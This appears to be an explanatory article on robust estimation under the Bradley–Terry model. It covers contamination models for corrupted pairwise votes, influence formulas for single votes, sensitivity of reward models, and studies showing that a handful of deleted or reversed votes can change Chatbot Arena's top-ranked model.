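# Robust estimation from corrupted and adversarial pairwise comparisons

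## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and the ways votes go wrong

A pairwise comparison, often called a vote, records that one of two items beat the other. The result may come from a person's judgement, as when a viewer picks the sharper of two photographs, or from an event, as when one tennis player beats another. Statisticians combine thousands or millions of votes into a ranking of all the items.

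Sport is the classic source of pairwise comparison data, but *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range. It lists datasets of 130,000 professional tennis matches among 1,800 players and 72,600 basketball games among just 30 teams, as well as 1.13 million votes on 21,200 comedy videos and 2.7 million on the emotions in 6,200 images. Websites and researchers collect votes like these from crowds of volunteers or paid workers.

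Language models have added two more uses. On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The leaderboard's public file holds nearly two million votes, according to *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026). Developers also use votes to train models. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit a reward model to these preferences. The reward model scores answers so that training can push a language model toward high-scoring ones.

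### The Bradley–Terry model

Almost all of this work rests on one formula. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its standard form in 1952. Each item i has a positive weight w_i, and the chance that i beats j is i's share of the two weights:

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

An item with weight 3 beats an item with weight 1 three times out of four. Writing θ_i = log w_i turns the weight into a score that may be any real number, and the same probability becomes

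P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

The probability that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives an even contest, a gap of 1 gives the stronger item a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Much of the literature calls this model Bradley–Terry–Luce, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability, and votes cannot determine the overall level of the scores. Analysts set that level by convention, either by making the scores sum to zero or by giving one chosen item a score of 0. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the others. An item's published score can also change without any new votes on that item, because votes on other items have shifted their scores.

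The usual way to get scores out of votes is maximum likelihood, which picks the scores under which the observed votes are most probable. Let W_ij be the number of votes in which i beat j, and n_ij = W_ij + W_ji the number of votes on the pair. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single votes, and its logarithm is

ℓ(θ) = Σ W_ij · log P(i beats j)

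with the sum running over all ordered pairs. Raising θ_i by a little increases the terms for i's wins and decreases the terms for its losses. At the maximum the two effects cancel. Differentiating and collecting terms gives one equation for each item:

Σ_j W_ij = Σ_j n_ij · P(i beats j)

The left side is the number of votes i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins in the same comparisons under the fitted scores. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the scores so that every item's observed wins equal its expected wins.

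Suppose A beats B in 30 votes out of 40, B beats C in 40 out of 60, and nobody compares A with C. Weights of 6, 2 and 1 fit these votes perfectly. They predict that B wins 10 of its 40 votes against A and 40 of its 60 against C, and the total of 50 matches B's actual wins. The same weights give A a 6/7 chance of beating C, even though the two were never compared, because the odds along the chain multiply (3:1 times 2:1 gives 6:1). Now suppose someone reverses 10 of B's wins over C. B and C become level, and A's odds against C fall from 6:1 to 3:1, although no vote involving A has changed. A vote's influence, meaning how far it can move a score, depends on where the vote sits in such chains.

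The equations rarely have a closed-form solution. Zermelo's method starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each weight by the item's wins divided by Σ_j n_ij/(w_i + w_j), which is the estimating equation rearranged. Fang and colleagues also describe a second family of estimators, the spectral methods. The best known, Rank Centrality, sets up a random walk that tends to step from an item to the items that beat it, and estimates each item's weight by the share of time the walk spends there. Maximum likelihood can fail even on good data. If an item wins every vote, raising its score always improves the fit, so its score has no finite estimate. Many analysts therefore add a small penalty on large scores.

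Honest people can also break the model's assumptions. The model supposes that all voters share one set of scores, and that the choice of which pair to compare does not depend on the items' strengths. Its scores also put the items in a single order, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C, which rules out cycles such as rock, paper, scissors. A vote that fits the model badly may therefore be a mistake, a lie, or a sincere preference that the model describes poorly.

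### Who meets whom

Which items people compare matters as much as how many comparisons they make. A comparison graph has a node for each item and an edge between any two items that people have compared. If the graph splits into two parts with no edge between them, the votes give no information about how the parts rank against each other, and the items have no common scale. If only a few edges connect the parts, their relative ranking depends entirely on the votes along those edges.

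Most theory assumes an Erdős–Rényi random graph, in which each possible pair of the n items enters the graph independently with the same probability p. With 1,000 items and p = 0.01, each item meets about ten opponents, regardless of strength or fame. The graph is very likely to be connected once p exceeds roughly log n / n, which for 1,000 items means about seven opponents each. Comparisons are also spread very evenly, with no group of items nearly cut off from the rest, and many proofs depend on this. In real data, however, chess players mostly meet others from their own country, and popular items draw more votes than obscure ones.

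### Contamination models

Some votes are wrong by mistake, and others are cast dishonestly by people with a stake in the result. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, attribute human annotators' errors to limited expertise, background knowledge and personal experience, and automated annotators' errors to the quality and amount of their training data. The paper is mainly about classification, but a worker choosing between two answers has the same limits. Sellers who create fake accounts to promote their products, by contrast, distort the votes deliberately.

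Proving anything about an estimator under such conditions requires a contamination model, a specification of what the error process or adversary may change, how much of it, and with what knowledge. Seven such models recur in work on pairwise votes.

| Contamination model | Unit corrupted | What the adversary knows | What bounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random flips | One vote, reversed | Nothing; chance does the reversing | The flip probability, below 1/2 |
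| Huber's mixture | One vote, drawn from an arbitrary distribution Q | Perhaps the true scores, but none of the honest votes | The probability ε that a vote comes from Q |
| Strong contamination | One vote, inserted, deleted or altered | All the honest votes, the true scores and the estimator | A share ε of the votes |
| Corrupted pairs | All the votes on one pair | All the honest votes and the true scores | The share of corrupted pairs at each item |
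| Corrupted voters | Everything one voter submits | The honest votes, the comparison graph, the estimator and the true scores | The number of Byzantine voters, F out of K |
| Choice of pairs | Which pairs people compare; the outcomes stay honest | The original random comparison graph | The adversary may add comparisons but not remove any |
| Budget over time | One vote, at any moment | Everything published so far; in harsher versions also the current vote or future ones | A total C over all rounds, with no limit on any single round |

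**Independent random flips.** Every vote comes out reversed with the same probability, whatever happens to the rest. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, arrive at this model by way of two populations. A share η of voters follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the others follow its mirror image, in which the weaker item has the stronger item's chance of winning. The probability that i beats j is then

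η · w_i/(w_i + w_j) + (1 − η) · w_j/(w_i + w_j)

which is what one gets by flipping each honest vote with probability 1 − η. Despite the paper's title, nobody in this model plans anything. With a tenth of votes flipped, an item that should win 75% of the time wins 70%. At η = 1/2 every vote is a fair coin toss and the data say nothing about the items. Suh and colleagues also consider a population that tosses coins, which is how a spammer behaves who answers without looking. The arithmetic is close: if 20% of votes are coin tosses, the win rates match those under a 10% flip rate.

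**Huber's mixture.** In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a model in which each observation comes from (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the honest distribution and Q can be any distribution. For votes, Q might always produce a win for one favoured item, or it might put all its votes on one close contest. Random flips are the special case in which Q is P with the winner and loser swapped. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe Huber's adversary as oblivious because it chooses Q without seeing the honest draws, and they note that it can add bad data but cannot remove good data. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that the mixture fixes only the expected number of corrupted observations, which matters in proofs. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 votes, the expected number is 100, but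 any given dataset may contain somewhat more or fewer.

In the **strong contamination** model, as Diakonikolas and Kane define it, the adversary inspects n honest samples, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. The number of corrupted samples now has a fixed limit. For rankings, the power to delete votes is the serious addition, because an adversary who can see the comparison graph can find the few votes that connect two groups of items and use the whole allowance on them.

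**Corrupted pairs.** *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) treats the compared pair as the unit of corruption. The data are one number per pair, the fraction of its votes that the first item won. An adversary who knows the honest data and the true weights can alter that number, delete the pair, or invent a comparison. All the votes on any other pair are honest. Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, object that this is unlikely in practice, since a dishonest crowd would tend to leave some bad votes on every pair. The objection is fair for a crowdsourcing site that assigns pairs at random. It is weaker where attackers choose what to vote on, because someone promoting a product has good reason to concentrate on comparisons with its close rivals.

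**Corrupted voters.** Datar and colleagues instead treat voters as the source of corruption. Of K voters, F are Byzantine, meaning they may answer in any way and may collude. A single adversary may control them all, and it knows which questions the honest voters received, how they answered, the comparison graph, the ranking algorithm and the true weights. A voter who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer, so asking again does not help. The analyst must assign pairs to voters before any votes come in and must know who cast each vote, information that a site with anonymous visitors may not have.

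**Choice of pairs.** This adversary influences which pairs are compared but does not falsify the outcomes. *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts with an Erdős–Rényi graph of pairs. The adversary sees the graph and can add any number of pairs, after which honest Bradley–Terry votes are collected on every pair in the enlarged graph. *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* (Lee, Makur and Singh, 2026) lets the adversary raise any pair's sampling probability from p to any value up to 1. Lee, Makur and Singh stress that the adversary is "not necessarily an 'attacker'". Their example is a database whose organisers widen its scope halfway through, so the original items are over-represented because there has been more time to compare them with one another.

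This counts as corruption even though the analyst ends up with more true votes, because extra edges in one region can make the graph as a whole more lopsided. Adding an edge can even lower the graph's spectral gap, a measure of how tightly connected it is, on which the accuracy of spectral methods depends. Yang and colleagues address this by weighting the observed pairs unequally to even out the graph. They compute the weights from the graph alone, without using the comparison results. Lee and colleagues use the same weights in the spectral method.

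**Corruption over time.** The models so far describe a finished dataset, but a leaderboard changes with every vote, and attackers can watch it change. Khosravi and Huo point out that limiting corruption to a share ε at every step cannot describe a burst of forged votes. Forging a win for an item that honestly wins half its votes moves the probability of that one vote from 1/2 to 1, so any per-step limit under 1/2 rules out even one certain forgery, let alone 300 in an hour. A limit on total corruption, usually written C in research on online learning, allows bursts because the attacker may use it all at once. Khosravi and Huo instead assume no limit and compute from the votes how many corrupted ones a claim such as "i leads j" could withstand.

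They consider three levels of attacker, all of whom see everything the platform publishes. A predictable attacker commits to a forgery before seeing what the honest vote would have been. A value-dependent attacker sees the vote and then decides whether to change it. An offline attacker sees the entire sequence, including future votes. They also separate forged votes from altered ones, because a forged win adds one to i's lead over j, while turning a loss into a win adds two.

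The same percentage of corruption can mean very different things under these models. Take 1,000 pairs with 20 votes each. An adversary who changes one vote on every pair corrupts 5% of the votes and 100% of the pairs. One who changes every vote on 50 pairs also corrupts 5% of the votes, but only 5% of the pairs. The percentage of voters can differ again, because on a site without a limit on votes per person, 1% of the voters may well cast 10% of the votes. Other units are also possible. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists ranking from pairwise comparisons among the settings in which to study contamination of whole rows and columns of a data matrix. For votes, this would mean contamination of every comparison involving certain items.

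### Scores, order and policy

A guarantee against corruption also has to say what it protects, and there are three common answers.

The most demanding goal is to recover the scores themselves, so that the estimated θ is close to the true one for every item, or at least on average. Agarwal and colleagues and Datar and colleagues both aim for this. Someone who wants to know whether A beats B 55% or 80% of the time needs accurate scores.

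Others need only the order, or only the set of the K best items. This is easier in some respects, because random flips pull every win probability toward one half without pushing any across it. The scores can end up too close together, but the favourite in each pair stays the same. However, a small average error does not guarantee the right order. If 99 of 100 scores are exactly right and the last is 0.5 too high, the root-mean-square error is only 0.05. Yet if that item's true score is 0.2 below the K-th best, it enters the top K and displaces a better one. Suh and colleagues and Yang and colleagues therefore work with the largest error on any single item and with the gap between the K-th and (K+1)-th scores.

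When people vote on a language model's answers, the developer wants a policy, the rule by which the model picks its answer to a prompt, that gives answers people would actually prefer. The developer fits a reward function r to the votes. This function gives each prompt-and-answer pair a score, and the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))). This is the Bradley–Terry model with a learned function in place of a list of scores. One widely used training set, HH-RLHF, has 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 answers, so each answer appears in only one comparison. Its comparison graph consists of separate pairs that only the shared function r links. A false vote about one prompt can therefore change the scores of answers to other prompts, including prompts that nobody has yet written.

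The error in r can differ from the error in the policy. Errors in r on answers that the trained model would never give do not harm the policy. But if r is too high for one bad kind of answer, the policy may be much worse, since training moves the model toward whatever scores high. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the votes without fitting r, so only the quality of the final policy can be measured.

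## How far a few votes move a Bradley–Terry score

Suppose people vote 100 times on each pair of items from A, B and C. A beats B 52–48, and A and B each beat C 80–20. That gives A 132 wins, B 128 and C 40.

The fitted scores rank the items by these win totals. Maximum likelihood makes each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. A and B each met C the same number of times, so whichever has the higher score has more expected wins, and therefore more actual wins.

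A therefore leads by four wins. Reversing an A-over-B vote takes a win from A and gives one to B, so two reversals level the totals at 130, and a third puts B first, 131 to 129. Those three votes are 1% of the 300. Someone who can only delete votes needs five, because deleting an A-over-B vote takes a win from A without adding one to B. Four deletions make a tie, and the fifth puts B ahead, 128 to 127.

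Changing votes that do not involve A can also move it out of first place. C beat B 20 times, and reversing five of those results gives B 133 wins, enough to pass A. Deleting five of them instead is also just enough, but A and B then have unequal schedules, so one has to refit the model to see the change.

### The influence formula

Refitting is easy with three items. For a large dataset, an approximation takes much less computation and also shows why some votes matter more than others.

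For one vote between i and j, let x be a list of numbers, one per item, with +1 for i, −1 for j and 0 for the rest. Let y be 1 if i won and 0 if j won, and let p be the fitted probability that i wins. The vote contributes y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. The derivative of this with respect to the scores is (y − p)x, so a win for i pushes i's score up and j's down, and a loss does the reverse. The factor y − p, called the surprise of the result, sets the size of the push. A win with a fitted probability of 0.8 has a surprise of 0.2, rising to 0.8 if the fitted probability was 0.2.

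At the maximum likelihood estimate the pushes of all the votes cancel. A new vote upsets the balance, and the scores shift until the pushes cancel again. A small shift Δθ changes the total push by −HΔθ, where H is the curvature of the log-likelihood:

H = Σ n_ij · p_ij(1 − p_ij) · x_ij x_ijᵀ

The sum runs over pairs, and n_ij is the number of votes on each. Setting (y − p)x − HΔθ to zero gives

Δθ ≈ H⁻¹x(y − p)

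Deleting a vote has the opposite effect. H has no inverse until the analyst fixes one item's score at 0, but the choice of item doesn't change the gaps between scores. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses this formula to predict how deleting, adding or reversing votes changes a leaderboard.

H is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix that describes how strongly each item is tied to the others. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, interpret H as an electrical circuit. Each pair of compared items is a wire with conductance n·p(1 − p). Sending one unit of current in at i and out at j produces the voltages H⁻¹x. The voltage difference between i and j is the effective resistance between them, and it equals the change in their score gap per unit of surprise.

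In the tournament, the wire between A and B has a conductance of about 100 × 0.25 = 25. The wires from A and B to C each have about 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16, and because they are in series, the route through C adds only 8. The total is 33, so the effective resistance is 1/33, or 0.030. A's fitted lead over B is 0.061. Reversing an A-over-B vote changes y by 1, whatever p was, and so reduces the lead by 0.030. Two reversals cancel the lead, which agrees with the count of wins. Deleting such a vote removes a surprise of only 0.485, so it reduces the lead by a little under half as much as a reversal.

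Deleting an upset therefore moves the scores most. C's wins over B each have a surprise of about 0.8, against 0.2 for B's wins over C, so deleting one of the upsets moves the scores about four times as far. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that the two votes whose deletion changes first place in the Chatbot Arena data are losses to models far down the table. Reversing a vote on a given pair has about the same effect whichever side won, because the old surprise and the new one always add up to 1.

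The circuit also shows that changing a vote between two items moves the gap between their scores at least as much as it moves the gap between any other pair. For example, reversing a C-over-B vote moves the gap between B and C by 0.039 and the gap between A and B by 0.015.

The formula treats H as fixed, but adding or deleting a vote changes it slightly. Oyarhoseini and colleagues correct for this with the vote's leverage, h = p(1 − p)·xᵀH⁻¹x, which is the vote's share of the information about its pair. They divide the predicted change by 1 − h for a deletion and by 1 + h for an addition. A reversal needs no correction, because H does not depend on who won. For an A–B vote, h is under 0.01, so the correction hardly matters.

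### Sampling error and significant leads

Effective resistance also measures sampling error. Han and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the balance of the comparison graph, the error in an estimated gap is approximately normal with a variance equal to the effective resistance. A's lead of 0.061 has a standard error of √0.030 = 0.17. If honest voters repeated the whole tournament, B would often come first, so it is not very alarming that three votes can put B ahead.

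Collecting more votes makes a given percentage lead more certain, but it does not raise the share of votes that must be reversed to erase it. Suppose A beats B by 501,000 votes to 499,000. The lead is two standard errors, which many analysts would call significant, yet reversing 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total, produces a tie. When n votes split almost evenly, about √n reversals erase a lead of two standard errors, which is 10% of 100 votes but only 0.1% of a million. Small leads become statistically detectable as votes accumulate because random errors largely cancel. Reversals that all favour the same item do not cancel.

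### Items with few votes

A vote also has a large effect when it involves an item with few votes. If voters compare a fourth item, D, only with A, the model can match D's record exactly, so D's score minus A's is log(wins/losses). Leaderboards often present scores on the Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of θ is 400/ln 10, or about 173.7 points.

With 5 wins in 10, D is level with A. Reversing two of its losses makes the record 7–3 and raises D's score by log(7/3) = 0.85, or 147 points. If D had won 500 of 1,000, the same two reversals would raise its score by only 1.4 points. The influence formula, evaluated at the even record, gives 139 points for the 10 comparisons and 1.4 for the 1,000. The first estimate is too low because the wire's conductance shrinks as the record becomes more lopsided.

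D gains the same 147 points on B and C, since it is connected to them only through A. The gaps among A, B and C do not change. A new model on a leaderboard is in a similar position even if it meets many opponents, because it still has few votes against each one.

With 10 wins out of 10, D's estimated score is infinite, as it is for any unbeaten item. One loss in an eleventh vote would bring D down to exactly 400 points above A. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that all the estimates are finite only if every item can reach every other by a chain of wins. Glickman restates the condition in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) as a requirement that every group of competitors both beat and lose to somebody outside the group. A connected comparison graph does not guarantee this, as Bong and Rinaldo point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence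 and Consistency of the MLE* (2021).

Glickman describes two remedies that amount to adding invented results. One gives every pair δ extra wins in each direction, usually a fraction. An analyst can choose δ by deciding how likely the winner of a pair's only game should be to win the next one. A 75% chance corresponds to δ = 1/2. The other remedy gives every item ρ wins and ρ losses against a phantom player whose score is fixed at 0. The phantom player also sets the overall level of the scores.

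Both keep the estimates finite, but light regularization does little against a few bad votes. On the D–A pair alone, adding half a win to each side turns 10–0 into 10.5–0.5 and gives D a lead of 529 points instead of an infinite one. At 7–3, the lead falls only from 147 points to 132. A much larger δ would protect D's score better, but it would also shrink real differences towards zero.

### Bounded surprise and unbounded features

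A vote's surprise is at most 1, whereas in ordinary linear regression one mistyped measurement can lie a million units from the fitted line and pull the line towards it. The list x is also bounded, since it always holds one +1 and one −1, so a vote on i and j pushes their scores by at most 1 each. The effective resistance determines how far the scores then move. It is at most 1/(n·p(1 − p)), the resistance of the direct wire, because extra routes only lower it. With 100 fairly even votes on a pair, one more vote changes the gap between their scores by at most about 0.02, or 3.5 points, unless its result is a clear upset.

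This protection weakens when the model represents items by features, as a reward model does. The simplest reward function is r = β·φ, where φ lists an answer's features and β gives their weights. The derivation above still holds if x is the difference between the two answers' features, but x can now be of any size.

Suppose the only feature is an answer's length in hundreds of words, and 1,000 votes compare answers that differ by 100 words, with the longer one winning half the time. Then β = 0 and H = 250, and one more such vote for the longer answer raises β by 0.5/250 = 0.002. If a vote instead favors an answer 2,000 words longer than its rival, then x = 20 and the formula gives a rise of 0.04. That vote's leverage is 0.4, and correcting for it reduces the rise to 0.029, which is still 14 times the effect of an ordinary vote.

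A mislabelled vote of this kind moves β more than an accurate one does. If the model already expects the longer answer to win by a wide margin, an accurate vote has almost no surprise and barely moves β, while a vote the wrong way has a surprise close to 1, which is multiplied by 20. Someone who writes the prompts or supplies the answers can also choose x, which a voter comparing two named items cannot do. The formula holds only for small changes in large reward models, because they learn their features during training. The discussion of reward models fitted to mislabelled preferences covers estimators that limit a vote's influence.

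### Strong preferences

Votes on lopsided pairs give little information about score gaps. A vote on an even pair adds 0.25 to the conductance, while one on a 99–1 pair adds about 0.01. Changing one vote to turn a 50–50 record into 51–49 moves the gap by 7 points, but changing one to turn 98–2 into 99–1 moves it by 122.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study what this does to pairs that nobody has compared. Because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, p_ik and p_kj together fix p_ij, and one can ask how fast p_ij changes as p_ik changes. Both depend on the same score gap, and each changes by p(1 − p) per unit of it, so

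∂p_ij/∂p_ik = p_ij(1 − p_ij) / [p_ik(1 − p_ik)]

The denominator is tiny when p_ik is near 0 or 1. In their example i beats k with probability 0.99 and k beats j with probability 0.02, which makes i a 67% favourite over j. The slope is about 22. If one trained model puts p_ik at 0.9801 and another at 0.9999, the first gives i an even chance against j, and the second gives it 99.5%. (The paper prints 0.96 for the second, but its own formula gives 0.995.)

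The slope is large only when one of p_ik and p_kj is near 0 and the other is near 1, as when i and j both almost always beat k. For it to exceed 20, one probability must be below about 0.05 and the other close to 1. If i almost always beats k and k almost always beats j, then i is almost certain to beat j, and small errors hardly matter. Xu and Kankanhalli also calculate what share of all possible combinations of p_ik and p_kj is sensitive. By their formula, the slope exceeds 2 in about 7% of combinations and 10 in about 0.3%. These shares treat every combination as equally likely, which may not be true of real preferences.

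Actual votes can produce the same effect. Suppose i beats k 99–1, j beats k 98–2, and nobody compares i with j. Reversing one of i's wins makes the two records equal and lowers i's estimated chance of beating j from 67% to 50%. A few direct votes between i and j would remedy this, because the 200 votes against k give only about as much information about the gap between i and j as three direct votes.

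Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for this sensitivity in a language model. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. One animal beat a second in 99% of the examples. The second beat the third in a share that they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points, and no example compared the first with the third. They then asked each trained model 200 times which animal it preferred. Preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 between models trained on comparatively similar data. Some of the swings fell outside the sensitive region, which they suggest may be due to biases in the language model or difficulties in training.

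The experiment is a weak test of the formula. For the first animal against the third, the formula predicts a jump from 0 to 84% between the first two settings (0 and 5%) and only a gradual rise afterwards. The experiment does show that a model trained on votes can abruptly reverse its prediction for a comparison missing from its data.

They argue that a developer must either accept this sensitivity or weaken the strong preferences. They also recommend collecting rankings of three or more options, which the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry, can fit. They show that the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive than the probability of a single pairwise preference. That comparison overstates the advantage of longer rankings, because Plackett–Luce implies exactly the same pairwise probabilities as Bradley–Terry for the same scores. Longer rankings can still help if they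 include direct comparisons that the pairwise data lack, though they cost more to collect.

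## How removing a handful of votes changes Chatbot Arena's top model

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Its leaderboard scores come from a Bradley–Terry model with an added rule for ties, which the basic model does not allow. According to Huang and colleagues, a win counts as two wins, and a tie counts as one win for each side. If A beats B 40 times, loses 30 times and ties 30 times, A's record becomes 110–90, a lead of 35 points on the Elo scale. Without the ties, the record would be 40–30 and the lead 50 points. The site then shifts all the scores so that a reference model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, has a score of 1,114.

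LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) lists several later changes. Since July 2025 the site has given less weight to votes from more frequent matchups, so that new models with few votes are fairly represented. It also limits repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards the chats, under 4% of the total, in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. Arena now shows a rank spread next to each model's rank, which is the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. The best rank in the range is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own.

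Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), so outsiders test public subsets, usually Arena-55k, which has 57,477 votes on 64 models. The tests described here use the tie rule but not the newer reweighting, which gives some votes more influence than others.

### Searching for the worst votes to lose

Huang and colleagues call a leaderboard top-k robust at level α if deleting at most a share α of the votes cannot change which models are in the top k. Arena-55k would be robust for k = 1 and α = 1% if deleting at most 574 votes could not change which model ranks first.

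Refitting the scores after deleting each possible set of votes is infeasible, because Arena-55k has 1.65 billion sets of just two votes. Huang and colleagues therefore adapt a shortcut called the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP), which Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) set out for economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. AMIP uses the influence formula to estimate how far deleting each vote would move a score gap, and it assumes that the effect of deleting a group is the sum of these single effects. The worst group of 574 votes is then the 574 with the largest effects in the harmful direction, which can be found by sorting.

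The whole test has five steps:

1. Fit the model to all the votes and note the top k.
2. List every pair with one model inside the top k and one outside. Among M models there are k(M − k) such pairs, or 63 for first place on Arena-55k. The top k changes only if some outsider passes some insider, so no other pairs matter.
3. Take the pair with the smallest gap and estimate each vote's influence on it, including votes between other models.
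4. Delete the share α of votes that does most to keep the insider ahead.
5. Refit the model exactly. If the outsider now leads, report a failure. Otherwise go on to the next pair.

On about 50,000 votes this takes under three minutes on a personal computer.

A reported failure is certain because the last step uses no approximation. The report lists the votes responsible, so anyone can check the result by deleting them and refitting. A pass is weaker evidence because it means only that the search found no such list.

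The search can miss a smaller set of votes because a group's effect may be much larger than the sum of its parts. Suppose D has been compared only with A and has won 9 votes out of 10, for a lead of log 9 = 2.20. The formula predicts that deleting one win lowers the lead by 0.11, so deleting eight should lower it by 0.89. Deleting eight actually leaves a record of 1–1 and no lead. Statisticians call a related problem masking, in which several votes matter a great deal together although none looks important alone. Searching one vote at a time and refitting after each deletion would help, but Huang and colleagues did not try it. Their counts are therefore upper limits on the number of deletions needed.

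### Two votes out of 57,477

On Arena-55k, deleting two votes, or 0.003% of the total, swaps the top two models, GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which one originally ranked first. Changing which models are in the top three takes 29 deletions, while the top five takes three and the top ten and top twenty take one each.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the test in May 2026 to reversing votes and adding new ones. Both groups also tested other leaderboards and two sports. These are the numbers of changes that were enough to put a new model, team or player first:

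| Dataset | Votes or games | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
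| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ATP men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |

The two sets of deletion counts differ in four rows, probably because the searches chose different votes. Both groups treat ties the same way, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues do not explain the difference. Huang and colleagues refitted after deleting their two votes, so five cannot be the minimum for Arena-55k if the two fits agree, and 179 is far too high for WebDev Arena.

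Where the contests are close, changing the top model takes about half as many reversed votes as deleted ones, as in the three-item tournament. Adding a loss for the leader against its closest rival should have about the same effect as deleting one of its wins, so about 92 added votes should change first place on MT-bench. Oyarhoseini and colleagues allowed additions of up to 5% of the votes (about 168) but found no change, probably because their search drew on a list that contains each possible matchup only once, and six models give only 15 matchups. Their result is therefore poor evidence that these leaderboards resist added votes.

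The overall ranking can be stable even when a few votes can change the top model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed 30 votes in Arena-55k, chosen to disturb the overall ranking as much as possible. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair, fell only to about 0.985, which means about 15 of 2,016 pairs swapped order.

### Experts and AI judges

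Deleting 1% of the votes changed the top model on every language model leaderboard in the table except MT-bench. MT-bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, written to separate strong models from weak ones, and its 58 judges are experts, mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the judges explain its stability. On the other leaderboards, members of the public write the prompts and vote.

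Part of the difference in stability comes from the number of models. MT-bench has six, so the average model appears in about 1,100 of its 3,355 votes. On Arena-55k, which has 64, the average model appears in about 1,800 of 57,477. Changing the top model takes 92 deletions on MT-bench, equal to 8% of an average model's votes, and two on Arena-55k, equal to 0.1%. By this measure MT-bench is about 75 times as stable, compared with nearly 800 times when the deletions are counted as a share of all votes (2.74% and 0.003%). The six models may also be further apart in strength than the 64. Nobody has run this test with experts and the public judging the same answers, so it is unclear how much expert judging contributes to the stability.

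Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference between human and AI judges. On Chatbot Arena, the human votes were more fragile for the top 1, 5, 10 and 20, and the AI judge's votes for the top 3. On MT-bench, the AI judge's votes were more fragile at every boundary they tested. Two datasets can rule out only a large, uniform difference.

### Removing a whole model

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also removed models one at a time, along with every vote that involved them. If the Bradley–Terry model described the votes perfectly, removing one model would change the order of the others only by chance. Real votes do not fit it exactly. Suppose voters compare each pair of models A, B and C 100 times. A beats B 52–48, A beats C 80–20, and B beats C 90–10. B comes first with 138 wins to A's 132. If C and its votes are removed, A comes first because it beat B 52–48.

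On Arena-55k, the model with the largest predicted effect appeared in 6.2% of the votes. Removing it moved 28 other models in the ranking, one of them by ten places, and caused five changes in top-ten membership. In the basketball data, removing a team that had played only 0.5% of the games moved 27 teams, one of them by 13 places. On MT-bench, removing a model that appeared in 30% of the votes changed nothing. Across the datasets, the number of votes a model appeared in was the best predictor of its effect, but the correlation was only 0.41.

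This sensitivity matters when a developer withdraws an old model. LMArena removes the model from the leaderboard but keeps its votes in the fit because they still provide information about the remaining models. Deleting those votes could change how the others rank.

### Is it only a near-tie?

A couple of votes may have been enough to swap the two GPT-4 versions simply because they were level. An experiment by Huang and colleagues helps test this explanation. They deleted a random 1% of the votes, refitted the model, and repeated this 100 times for each dataset. First place changed in 23 of the 100 trials on Arena-55k and in none of the trials on the eight other datasets.

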